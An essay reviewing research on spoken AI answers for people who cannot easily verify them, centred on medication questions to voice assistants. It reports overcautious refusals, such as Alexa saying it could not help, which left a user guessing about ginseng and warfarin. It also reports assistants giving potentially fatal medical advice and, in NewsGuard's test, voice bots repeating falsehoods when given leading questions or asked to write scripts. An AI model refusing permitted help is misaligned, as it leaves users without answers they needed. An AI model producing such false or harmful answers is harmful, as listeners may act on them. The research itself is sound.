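# Voice AI for people who cannot check the answer: drivers, older adults, blind people and people who read little

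## Who cannot check a spoken answer, and what could be asked of the system

Voice AI is software that takes a spoken question and speaks its answer. It includes assistants on phones and home speakers, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, as well as the voice modes of chatbots, assistants in cars, and helplines that people can call from any phone. The newer ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. These models can answer almost any question fluently, and their wrong answers can sound just like their right ones. People use voice AI for music and timers, but they also ask it what medicine to take, which road to follow, when to spray a crop and whether a landlord can evict them.

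People who use AI are usually advised to double-check what it tells them. That is hard for someone who is driving, cannot see, reads little, or habitually takes the speaker's word.

### What speech takes away

A spoken-only answer is one that the user hears but cannot see, reread or follow to a source at that moment. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026), a study of phone displays for voice conversations, describes speech as "linear and transient". The words come in a fixed order and are gone once spoken, so the listener has to remember the start of an answer while listening to the rest. Someone reading about a medicine can go back and compare the dose with the warning, but a listener who missed the word "not" can only ask again, and a language model may then word its answer differently.

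The listener also tends to get only one answer. Ma and Liu (2020), in *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants*, wrote that the assistants of the time gave a single response even to open-ended questions. A page of search results puts several sources side by side, so a reader can see where they disagree. Chatbots have weakened this advantage of the screen. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) notes that generated answers compress many sources into one narrative, which can hide uncertainty and dispute. But a written answer can still include links and bold type. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, point out that such cues are lost in audio. They also cite evidence that listeners form a first judgement at the beginning of an utterance, and that this judgement can influence their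 final decision. If this holds for voice assistants, listeners will have formed a first judgement before they hear a caveat at the end of an answer.

Spoken answers leave little room for caveats. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the grader looks for replies that do not overwhelm the listener, typically two to four sentences long. Wolter and colleagues' prototype answered direct questions in one sentence of under 25 words. Both limits make sense because long spoken answers overload memory, but they mean that words about uncertainty leave fewer for the answer itself.

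People with a screen do not check everything. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) reports that users often do not look at cited sources in any meaningful way. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four search tasks, and those who relied on the chatbot alone verified almost nothing. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 33 participants said they always checked a chatbot's answers, 51 did not mention checking, and 115 checked under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong. Those 115 would lose the most if answers were only spoken, because they would have nowhere to look when they grew suspicious.

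The catch rate is the chance that a user notices a wrong answer before acting on it. The nearest measurements concern speech recognition errors rather than false facts. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 sighted native English speakers say a sentence, hear the computer's version of it once, and judge whether the two matched. At normal speed, they judged correctly 80% of the time. Across the whole experiment, however, they could locate only 49% of the errors, and only 2% of the extra words the recogniser had added. Yet 94% of them rated errors at normal speed as easy to spot. Earlier work that Nowrin and Vertanen cite found that blind listeners identified 42% of such errors and sighted listeners 38%, which was not a significant difference.

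These listeners knew the right sentence because they had just spoken it. Someone who asks about a drug interaction has nothing to compare the answer with, so listeners may catch an even smaller share of plausible false facts, although they would notice an absurd one.

### The four groups

Drivers can see and read but must keep their eyes on the road. They also have little attention to spare. Wolter and colleagues cite an on-road study in which a conversation of several turns with an in-car AI demanded about as much of drivers as a hands-free phone call. Ji and colleagues add that sighted people generally understand less by ear than most people with a visual impairment, so a driver may well understand a spoken answer less well than they do. The difficulty ends with the trip, though, and a driver can often stop, ask a passenger, or read the transcript that many voice modes keep. That is little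 help with a question about the next exit, which the driver will have passed by then.

Unlike a driver, a blind person still has difficulty checking an answer after the trip ends, but can use a screen reader (software that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display), touch, smell or a sighted person's help. All fourteen blind people interviewed for *Siri Talks at You* (Abdolrahmani, Kuber and Branham, 2018) relied on screen readers, and one always double-checked the appointments he had dictated to Siri before sending invitations. Checking is harder when the evidence is visual, like the print on a box.

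Blind people also do more of their everyday tasks by voice. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), written for the American Foundation for the Blind, reports a survey of 1,735 American adults conducted between July and October 2025, of whom 368 were blind or had low vision. Voice assistants were the most common form of AI, used by 88% of the sample, but the survey included only people who already used AI, so this figure does not apply to the American public. Among voice assistant users, 87% of blind and low-vision respondents used them for quick web searches, compared with 74% of sighted respondents, and 69% used them for news or weather, compared with 43%.

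People who read little are a much larger group. About 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, an article from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics, in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, puts adult literacy at 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa.

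Those rates count people who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026). They do not show who can read health instructions, so the number of people who could not check a spoken answer against a medicine leaflet must be higher than the number counted as illiterate. In the United States alone, 59 million adults read at or below the lowest levels, according to ProLiteracy's *Adult Literacy Facts* (2025). Many of them can read something. The OECD finds that most adults with low foundational skills understand basic sentences, but with effort. Someone in this group may also be able to ask a child, a neighbour or a shopkeeper who reads well, but that takes time and means telling that person the question.

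Many older adults could check an answer but do not, so they belong here for a different reason. In February 2025 the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 about AI. In the previous year, 51% had used a voice assistant. Half were not confident that they could tell when information from AI was incorrect, rising to 57% among those in fair or poor health. AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that by February 2026, 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question.

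In the Michigan poll, 46% of respondents had little or no trust in what AI told them, so it would be unfair to call older adults gullible. Respondents who had used AI trusted it more than those who had not, and were more confident that they could spot its errors. There is reason to doubt that kind of confidence, because the listeners who found errors easy to spot still missed half of them. Failing to check is also not limited to older people, as the behaviour of the chatbot users above shows.

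Having "no means of checking" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the question and the time of day as much as on the person. The groups also overlap. A 75-year-old woman with failing sight who lives with her daughter can have a label read to her at supper but not at three in the morning.

### One question, answered six ways

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner, a medicine that makes clots less likely, asks a voice assistant what to take for a headache. Doctors generally tell these patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and any aspirin that wasn't prescribed, because these drugs increase the risk of bleeding. The usual choice is acetaminophen (paracetamol), though large regular doses can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a common blood thinner. A headache that is sudden and severe, or that follows a blow to the head, may mean bleeding inside the skull and needs emergency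 care.

A system that missed the words "blood thinner" might recommend ibuprofen, which would sound sensible because it is a sensible answer for many other people. Read-back, in which the system repeats the question aloud, lets the user correct a mishearing, but it doesn't help when the system heard correctly and gives a factually wrong answer. A designer can ask for several different things to address that second problem.

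*Stricter honesty* means that the spoken answer includes how sure the system is and what the answer is based on. For example, the system might say, "Probably acetaminophen. I'm confident that's the usual advice with blood thinners, but I don't know your dose or what else you take." The user gets a full answer and a reason to mention any other pills they take.

*Conservative answering* means requiring more confidence before answering, or giving only the part of the answer that is safe to act on. The system might reply, "Don't take ibuprofen, naproxen or any aspirin your doctor hasn't prescribed. They can make you bleed." This rules out the most likely mistakes but doesn't tell the user what to take for the headache.

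*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer a particular question because it is not confident enough of the answer, as in "I'm not sure enough about that one to tell you what to take." *Refusal* means that it declines to answer a whole kind of question, however confident it is, as in "I can't answer questions about medicines." *Withholding* covers both where the difference does not matter. The two can sound much alike, but asking again and naming the drug may help after an abstention, while no rewording should help after a refusal.

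A *disclaimer* is a fixed warning attached to an answer, as in "You can take acetaminophen. This is not medical advice, so please consult your doctor." Stricter honesty also adds caution, but a disclaimer stays the same however confident the system is. The same warning would follow an answer about cough drops or the wrong answer about ibuprofen, so it cannot help the listener tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

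In a *handover*, the system passes the question to a human or leaves it until the user can check the answer. It might say, "Your pharmacist can tell you. Shall I call now?" For a driver, it might send a message with the answer and its source, to open after parking. The same message would work for a blind person with a screen reader, but a person who reads little would need someone at home to read it out.

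A single reply can combine several of these. For example, the conservative reply above and the offer to ring the pharmacist fit in four short sentences, about as much as a voice designer would allow.

### A wrong answer or no answer

Users may not catch a wrong answer. Even people with relevant training follow bad advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, in scenarios with little ambiguity. When the chatbot carried the health department's name, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones, apparently because that version slowed them down. The way an answer is presented can therefore help users catch more errors, which is the hope behind stricter honesty.

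Withholding an answer, on the other hand, may leave the person with nothing. The user's *fallback* is what they do then, such as calling a doctor, guessing or doing nothing. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) compared two chatbots, one of which would not prescribe medication, with participants in urban India. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Overall, 54% preferred the chatbot without this restriction, but the margin was not statistically significant. A preference also does not show what people would do after being turned away.

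Whether withholding an answer protects the person with the headache depends on how likely the answer was to be wrong, whether they would have noticed, and what they do instead. The last factor matters a good deal. If a pharmacy is open around the corner, a refusal means a short walk. At midnight, with a box of ibuprofen in the drawer, they may take the same tablet that a wrong answer would have recommended, and a flat refusal also leaves out the warning about a sudden, severe headache.

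## Medication questions put to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

Between December 2017 and February 2018, people in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston asked voice assistants a question close to the headache question above. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, 2018) examined what could happen if members of the public asked Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant about medicines and emergencies and then acted on the replies. None of the three ran on a large language model at the time, so the results do not show how often today's assistants make mistakes.

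### The 2018 experiment

The 54 participants had an average age of 42, and all but two had adequate health literacy. Only 15% used a voice assistant regularly. The researchers included only native English speakers because the assistants had misheard other speakers too often in a pilot.

Each participant worked through two medication problems and one emergency with each assistant. They read each problem on paper, handed it back, and kept only a card with the medical terms. They then had five minutes to question the assistant in their own words, as many times as they liked, before telling the researcher what they would do. The problems were deliberately made hard by having the right answer depend on several facts at once. In the headache problem, the person was allergic to nuts, had asthma and took a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat.

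An internist and a pharmacist rated the potentially harmful actions from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death). They rated the worst possible outcome, allowing for the person repeating the action. A rating of "death" therefore means the action could kill someone, however unlikely that is.

The researchers had complete data for 394 tasks. In 226 of them, the participant gave up or ran out of time without naming an action. Of the other 168 tasks, 49 (29%) ended in an action that could have caused some harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. These were 12% and 7% of all 394 tasks. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a follow-up from the same group (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), describes the 29% and 16% as shares of "queries", but they are shares of the 168 tasks, and participants typically made five attempts at a single task.

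Neither pair of figures includes the harm that can come from getting no answer. The researchers counted a task as potentially harmful only if the participant named a harmful action, and in 73 of the 125 emergency tasks participants named no action. In one emergency task, a friend at dinner has trouble breathing and a puffy face, both possible signs of a severe allergic reaction. Someone who questions a voice assistant for five minutes and then gives up could have called an ambulance five minutes earlier.

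This gap affects the comparison between the assistants. In the table, the potentially fatal actions are also included among the potentially harmful ones.

| Assistant | Tasks | No action named | Action named | Potentially harmful | Potentially fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 100 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| All | 394 | 226 | 168 | 49 | 27 |

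Alexa led to only two potentially harmful actions, largely because 92% of the tasks participants tried with it ended without any action. Bickmore describes Siri as the most likely to cause harm, and 21% of Siri tasks led to a potentially harmful action, compared with 16% for Google Assistant. But among tasks that ended in an action, Google Assistant had the higher rate, with 35% of actions potentially harmful, compared with 27% for Siri. Participants reached only eleven actions with Alexa, too few to compare.

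Siri also had a screen, since it ran on an iPad, while the other two assistants ran on small speakers. It often answered with a list of web pages that participants could open. This helps explain why Siri's users settled on an action so often. They also trusted it more, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7, against 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. Some liked seeing their question in print and choosing between sources, which a spoken-only answer doesn't allow. Even so, more than a quarter of the actions Siri's users settled on could have hurt them. The screen may have prevented some mistakes, but the assistants differed in too many other ways to tell.

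The researchers traced how 44 of the harmful actions came about. They attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the participant alone and 11 to both. Most often, in nine cases, the participant left out a detail and got a correct answer to the incomplete question. But in 24 cases the participant began with a complete and correct question. One told Siri that they took OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded it was fine to drink until ten. In another case, Google Assistant gave a correct answer that was too long to follow by ear, so the participant acted on only part of it.

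Alexa's failure to answer could also be dangerous. One participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. Alexa defined both words but answered a question about ginseng and the FDA, the American drug regulator, with "Sorry, I don't know that one." The participant guessed that ginseng was safe, a decision the judges rated as potentially fatal. Even without information about ginseng, a system could have given the safer answer that anyone taking Coumadin should ask a pharmacist before starting a herbal product.

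### A test of read-back and disclaimers

The 2021 follow-up tested two protections that a designer could add to any voice assistant. In March and April 2020, 32 people each read four scripted medication questions aloud to four simulated assistants, and a researcher operating the system played synthetic speech in reply. The advice came word for word from Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in the earlier study, and clinicians had judged all of it harmful for the person in the question. For the headache question, the assistant suggested aspirin and common painkillers such as Advil (ibuprofen) and Aleve (naproxen), which the person needed to avoid. Another reply suggested the decongestant Sudafed to a person being treated for high blood pressure.

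Every reply began with a read-back of the question. Half of the read-backs were accurate, and half were garbled with mistakes Siri had made. In the garbled headache question, the asthma became "a bad smell" and the blood thinner became "blood planning". Half of the replies also ended with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Each participant heard all four combinations, one per question, for a total of 128 trials.

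After each reply, the researchers asked participants what they would do. In 54 trials they said they would follow the harmful advice, in 43 look for more information, in 23 contact a health professional, and in 8 do nothing.

The disclaimer made participants clearly more likely to contact a professional. They would do so in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer and in only 4 of the 64 without it. Still, in the other 45 trials with the disclaimer, they chose something else. Bickmore and colleagues do not report how many of the 54 decisions to follow the advice came after the disclaimer, so it is unclear whether the warning influenced people who would otherwise have taken the wrong pill or mainly those who would have looked further anyway.

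Participants would follow the harmful advice in 33 trials after the assistant read their question back accurately, and in 21 after it read back a garbled version. The garbled read-back partly worked, because it revealed that the assistant had misheard, but it is worrying that people would still take advice meant for someone with "a bad smell" in a third of those trials. The accurate read-back made bad advice more convincing. "The trust comes right there," one participant said of hearing the question repeated correctly.

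The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The paper reports χ²=3.1 and p=.04, but with one degree of freedom, that χ² gives a p-value of about .08 in the usual two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The p-value falls below the customary .05 only in a one-sided test, which allows only for a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted that a garbled read-back would put people off, but the result needs repeating with more people.

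If the effect is real, read-back helps users catch mishearing but can falsely reassure them when the system hears correctly and then gives a wrong answer. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind of error is more common. As speech recognition improves, a larger share of wrong answers will follow a correct read-back. For people whose speech is still often misheard, such as some older people and non-native speakers, the benefit of the warning may outweigh the harm of false reassurance.

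Bickmore and colleagues suggest that the assistant also check what the user has understood and plans to do. The participant in the OxyContin case asked aloud whether they could drink until ten, and an assistant that checked for misunderstandings could have corrected the mistake. Asking "So what are you going to take?" might catch similar mistakes, though the researchers did not test this.

In the interviews, participants disagreed about the disclaimer. Some thought it made the assistant seem more professional, and most took it as a reminder not to follow the advice without question. Others thought it stated the obvious or was there to protect the company. One summed it up as "Cover Yourself". Several complained about the length, and one said the extra words made the answer more confusing. The disclaimer had 15 words, more than half of what Wolter and colleagues' phone prototype allowed for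 an entire answer. Participants also expected to stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

The experiment could not measure that fatigue, because each person heard the disclaimer only twice. Bickmore and colleagues still recommend always using read-back, but using warnings sparingly, when someone asks for medical advice they could act on. Given their result, I would not count an accurate read-back as a safety measure for a medication question unless something else in the reply guards against a wrong answer.

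The findings are also limited because participants only said what they would do about an invented problem and took no medication. Their average age was 42, 30 of the 32 had adequate health literacy, and all were native English speakers. A person who reads little, or who has no doctor to call, might react quite differently to the same disclaimer. Because the advice was always harmful, the experiment could not show how often a disclaimer sends people to a doctor when the answer is good, or whether an accurate read-back helps them accept a good answer.

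### After language models

In 2018, many failures were obvious to the user. Someone who had asked Alexa the same question six times knew they had no answer. Language models nearly always give an answer, and their medical knowledge is far better, but people do not necessarily make better decisions with them.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups typed their questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the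 same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, much as Siri's and Google Assistant's users had left out details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A listener would have had to choose from memory. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

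The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Their study, like the Northeastern ones, used invented cases. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a real case of harm, in which a ChatGPT user went to hospital with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt.

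Fewer recent studies have used speech. In Wardle, Urbani and Wang's *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* (2025), 27 people in the United States asked Google, ChatGPT and Alexa health questions in 2024. Most of the native English speakers ignored Alexa's voice and read the answer on the screen. Of the 27 participants, 17 would not normally use Alexa for such questions. People who can read an answer may well prefer to, so they are a poor guide to how people who cannot read it use voice assistants.

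*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a spoken-only answer. Its 81 participants, mostly under 35, read a description of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation, with no text on the screen, and chose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation differed from their choice and in 1.2% when it matched. When it matched, their confidence also rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

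The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment does not measure how often people catch errors. It does suggest that people are least likely to catch an error when the assistant agrees with what they already think, for example that ibuprofen is fine. Hearing an answer spoken may also make it slightly more credible. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults answers about medicines, travel and other subjects. Those who also heard a voice read the text aloud had 12% higher odds of giving a better accuracy rating.

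Stricter honesty is meant to counter this misplaced confidence, but a word such as "probably" may not be enough. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 written chatbot replies. Tentative wording made almost no difference to how confident the replies sounded. When the published ratings are averaged, accurate replies scored 5.4 out of 7 when worded firmly and 5.3 when worded tentatively, and inaccurate replies scored 4.0 and 4.1. One tentative but inaccurate reply said a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

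Disclaimers did not have a consistent effect in that survey either. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% across those without. This does not overturn the 2021 result, because the survey varied the medical problem and the wording of the disclaimer at once. The researchers, who are not described as clinicians, also decided for themselves which replies were accurate. Still, the survey gives little reason to rely on a stock warning. Neither study tested a spoken reply that says what information is missing, such as "I don't know whether you take a blood thinner, and that changes the answer", but such a reply would at least tell the listener what to do next.

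Medical knowledge alone is not enough to answer some questions. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients, aged 72.5 on average, who practised dressing a wound with help from a voice-only assistant that a researcher operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 42% depended on something the assistant could not know from the instructions, such as what the patient was holding. A typical question was "Is this the tape?"

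The researchers later gave the transcribed questions to six language models. Even with explicit instructions not to assume anything they could not observe, the models made at least one error in 47.5% of replies on average. The best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%. The errors ranged from wrong medical guidance to mentioning the next step too early. GPT-4o, one of the six models, graded the replies. The six also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the problem persisted in systems newer than those of 2024.

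One patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?" Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no camera, replied that it appeared to be. The researchers, working with a medical professional, wrote a different reply, "The Vaseline is in a labeled packet." This conservative answer gives the patient a way to check without implying that the model can see the product. It works only if the patient can read the packet. A blind patient, or one who reads little, would need another clue, such as how the packet feels, or a call to the clinic.

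## Older adults who ask a home speaker about their health

Among smart speaker users aged 65 and over, 21% now ask their speaker about their health, up from 11% in 2024, according to *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health*, an article from the market research firm EMARKETER. A home speaker without a screen gives them only spoken answers.

In their 2021 paper on read-back and disclaimers, Bickmore and colleagues wrote that older adults used speakers most often to search by voice, that health was the most frequent topic, and that "many users trusted any information they received". The study they cite is smaller than this summary suggests, and its claims about trust are more cautious.

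### What seven people asked Alexa

For *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use* (2020), Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater put an Amazon Echo Dot in the homes of seven Americans aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, none used a computer or smartphone every day, and six lived alone. Of the 1,049 commands the researchers analysed, 34.9% were requests for information, and 16.1% of those were about health. That is roughly 59 health questions, or an average of one every two days for each of the six people who asked any.

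The older adults asked about Parkinson's disease, diabetes and hepatitis, about healthy blood pressure, and about drugs such as prednisone and Prozac. One man said, "Alexa my foot hurts what can i use to make it better," which was too complicated for Alexa at the time. The logs recorded only what the users said, so nobody knows how many of the replies were right.

Pradhan and colleagues wrote that "some" participants would believe anything the speaker told them, and that others wanted to check but did not. The later paper changed "some" to "many", though seven people are too few to show much about older adults in general. An 83-year-old woman found Alexa more credible than asking someone, and quoted it to win an argument about a celebrity. A 71-year-old wanted to compare its answers with what she found on her computer, but the computer was slow and needed repair.

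The same 71-year-old also used Alexa to check her doctor's advice. When it, too, recommended exercise and a careful diet for diabetes, she concluded that "it must be true". Because she used the speaker as a second opinion, a wrong answer could have harmed her even though she had already asked her doctor.

Home studies of speakers based on language models have barely begun. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage study in an assisted living community, where residents can talk to a language model through an Echo Dot. For now, most of what is known about older people's habits comes from speakers that often failed to understand them. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults’ Interactions* (2024), researchers recorded Alexa in 15 homes for four weeks and found that it frequently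 misunderstood what people wanted.

### Why an older listener may not check

An older adult with hearing loss may mishear a correct answer without noticing, such as hearing "fifty" when the home speaker said "fifteen." Having the speaker repeat the question does not catch this error, because the person misheard the answer. Having it say "fifteen, one five" might, and so might having it ask the person to repeat the dose.

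A person with a poor memory may hear the whole answer but forget part of it before reaching the medicine cabinet. Three of Pradhan and colleagues' seven participants had some trouble with memory, and two liked being able to ask Alexa the same thing repeatedly. A speaker can help by keeping the answer short and repeating it word for word on request. People with poor memories often know they are at risk. In a poll of Americans over 50 reported in MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, 20% had little or no confidence that they could spot false health information, and the share was higher among those who rated their memory as fair or poor.

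Other people hear and remember well but never learned to search the web. They may not think to look for a second source, or know which one to believe. Some speakers name a source, such as the Mayo Clinic, but Pradhan and colleagues cite research showing that older adults pay less attention to such cues than younger adults do. A speaker held to a stricter standard of honesty therefore has to do more than name a website. It could say "The leaflet in the box should say the same," which tells listeners who can read small print where to check.

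Trust can also grow with use. In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She’s Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave Echo Dots to 13 people living alone, whose average age was 76. After eight weeks, 11 said they were completely comfortable with the device or had begun to rely on it. They mostly used it for alarms, weather, music and shopping lists, and some used it for reminders to take medicine. Their trust was reasonable for those tasks, but a speaker that does them reliably may still be wrong about a drug interaction.

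In the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging, 70% of respondents who had used AI had at least some trust in it, compared with 34% of those who had not, though people who already trust AI may be more willing to try it.

A pleasant manner may add to the effect. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant based on a language model explained a reminder or an emergency alert. Participants rated the explanations more favourably when the assistant was agreeable, whether it cited an earlier conversation or live information from the home. They were not asked to look for errors, so the result does not show that a friendly voice hides mistakes. But it gives designers a reason not to use a warm tone to make an uncertain answer more appealing than the evidence justifies.

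### The sceptics, and the case against a rule based on age

Many older people question what a speaker tells them. In earlier work that Zubatiy and colleagues review, seven people with mild cognitive impairment and their carers spent 20 weeks trying a speaker that gave medication reminders. Users asked it questions like "Are you sure I have not taken it". About 38% of all interactions came from such misunderstandings, in which the speaker could not explain itself and people repeated themselves or told it about their pill organisers.

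"Are you sure?" was the right question, because following a mistaken reminder could mean taking a second dose. The speaker only had the information someone had given it. A more honest reply would be, "You haven't told me that you took it. Is today's section of your pillbox empty?" The user can then check by sight or touch, without searching for anything.

Older people are also cautious about AI in general. In the Michigan poll, 47% of those who had used AI for health information thought humans were better at providing it, and 10% preferred AI. But people who doubt an answer don't always check it, and the 71-year-old with the broken computer intended to check but never did.

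Younger people may check AI's health answers less than older people do. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those aged 18 to 29, 21% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among people over 30. Young adults' greater use of AI does not explain the whole gap. In that age group, 36% had asked such a question, and nearly six in ten of them did not follow up, compared with 42% of askers of all ages. Some questions need no doctor, and the poll did not ask specifically about speakers. In a second KFF poll, in May, younger adults were more confident than older ones that they could tell whether health information from AI was true.

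A rule that made speakers more cautious with everyone over 65 would therefore miss many of the people who need that caution, and it would offend some of those it was meant to protect. In the interviews for *Alexa, I Do Not Want to Be Patronized* (2023), 19 people aged 65 to 86 often raised the fear that a voice assistant would patronise or manipulate them, and they linked this fear to a need for independence that grew stronger with age. An, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, reviewed 72 papers and found that older adults were mostly reluctant to use conversational agents for health, partly because they feared losing independence.

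Age is relevant because older people take more medicines on average, so a careless answer about a painkiller is more likely to hurt them. The speaker can ask every user, "Do you take anything else?" This also protects a 40-year-old on a blood thinner, and it avoids treating a healthy older person as confused. Users who have trouble with hearing or memory can choose settings such as slower speech or a written copy of the answer sent to a daughter.

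### NewsGuard's test of three voice bots

Whether older users need to check the answers depends on how often the newer speakers are wrong. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested for one kind of error on behalf of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They put 20 false claims to ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on a language model. Five claims were about health, and the rest were about American politics, world news and foreign disinformation.

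In the test closest to ordinary use, the researchers asked a neutral question about whether a claim was true. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each repeated one falsehood in 20, and Alexa+ repeated none. The researchers also asked leading questions, such as how or why something had happened, that assumed the claim was true. Finally, they told the bots to write a script presenting the claim as fact.

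| Bot | Neutral question | Leading question | Request for a script | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 13 of 60 |
| Gemini Live | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 14 of 60 |
| Alexa+ | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |

ChatGPT failed on 50% of the scripts and Gemini on 45%. NewsGuard's page gives these rates in a later paragraph but reverses them in its opening. Only the later figures are consistent with the totals of 13 failures for ChatGPT and 14 for Gemini, given the rates for neutral and leading questions in NewsGuard's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*.

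Few people ask a kitchen speaker for a fake radio report, so we can learn little about older users from the headline rates. The results for leading questions are more relevant. Someone who has heard a rumour from a neighbour may well ask why a vaccine is dangerous instead of whether it is, and Gemini failed on a fifth of questions phrased that way.

The bots did better on health than on most other subjects. Of 15 health prompts each, Gemini failed on one and ChatGPT and Alexa+ on none. The three bots together therefore gave a false answer to at most one of their 15 neutral health questions. This is reassuring about well-known health myths, but the sample is tiny. Even a perfect score on 20 neutral questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

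A perfect score is also a poor measure of how useful Alexa+ is, because Blachez and colleagues counted a reply as a failure only if it repeated the falsehood. A correction passed, but so did "I can't help you with that," which leaves the listener without an answer. The researchers report that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, but they give no figure.

All 20 claims were false, so a speaker that rejected every claim would have scored as well as Alexa+. The test cannot show whether Alexa+ would confirm a true claim, such as that people taking warfarin should avoid ibuprofen. The older Alexa's low count of harmful actions in the 2018 medication experiment was similarly misleading. A fairer test would mix true claims with false ones and count unhelpful replies separately.

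Amazon attributes Alexa+'s results to its sources. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on the Associated Press, Reuters, the *New York Times* and other news organisations, including more than 200 local newspapers, and that the company has other safeguards. Vetted news should help with a rumour that reporters have already investigated, but it is less likely to help with a question about two particular pills, because the answer depends on drug labels and the person's health. As NewsGuard acknowledges, none of the three companies discloses enough to explain why the results differed.

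### What caution costs someone who lives alone

Without the speaker, many of these users would drop the question. Four of Pradhan and colleagues' seven participants said Alexa led them to look up things they might otherwise have let go. One said that without it she would probably just "forget it", because she was too slow on a computer. In Tang and colleagues' study, a woman who kept hearing that the speaker couldn't help tried rephrasing her request and then gave up.

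Asking a relative also has drawbacks. The 71-year-old said her grandchildren became frustrated when she forgot what they had told her, and another participant liked that Alexa never asked why she wanted to know. A speaker that refers every health question to the family takes away some of the independence people value it for. In the Michigan poll, 80% of those who had used a voice assistant in the past year said it helped them live safely and independently at home.

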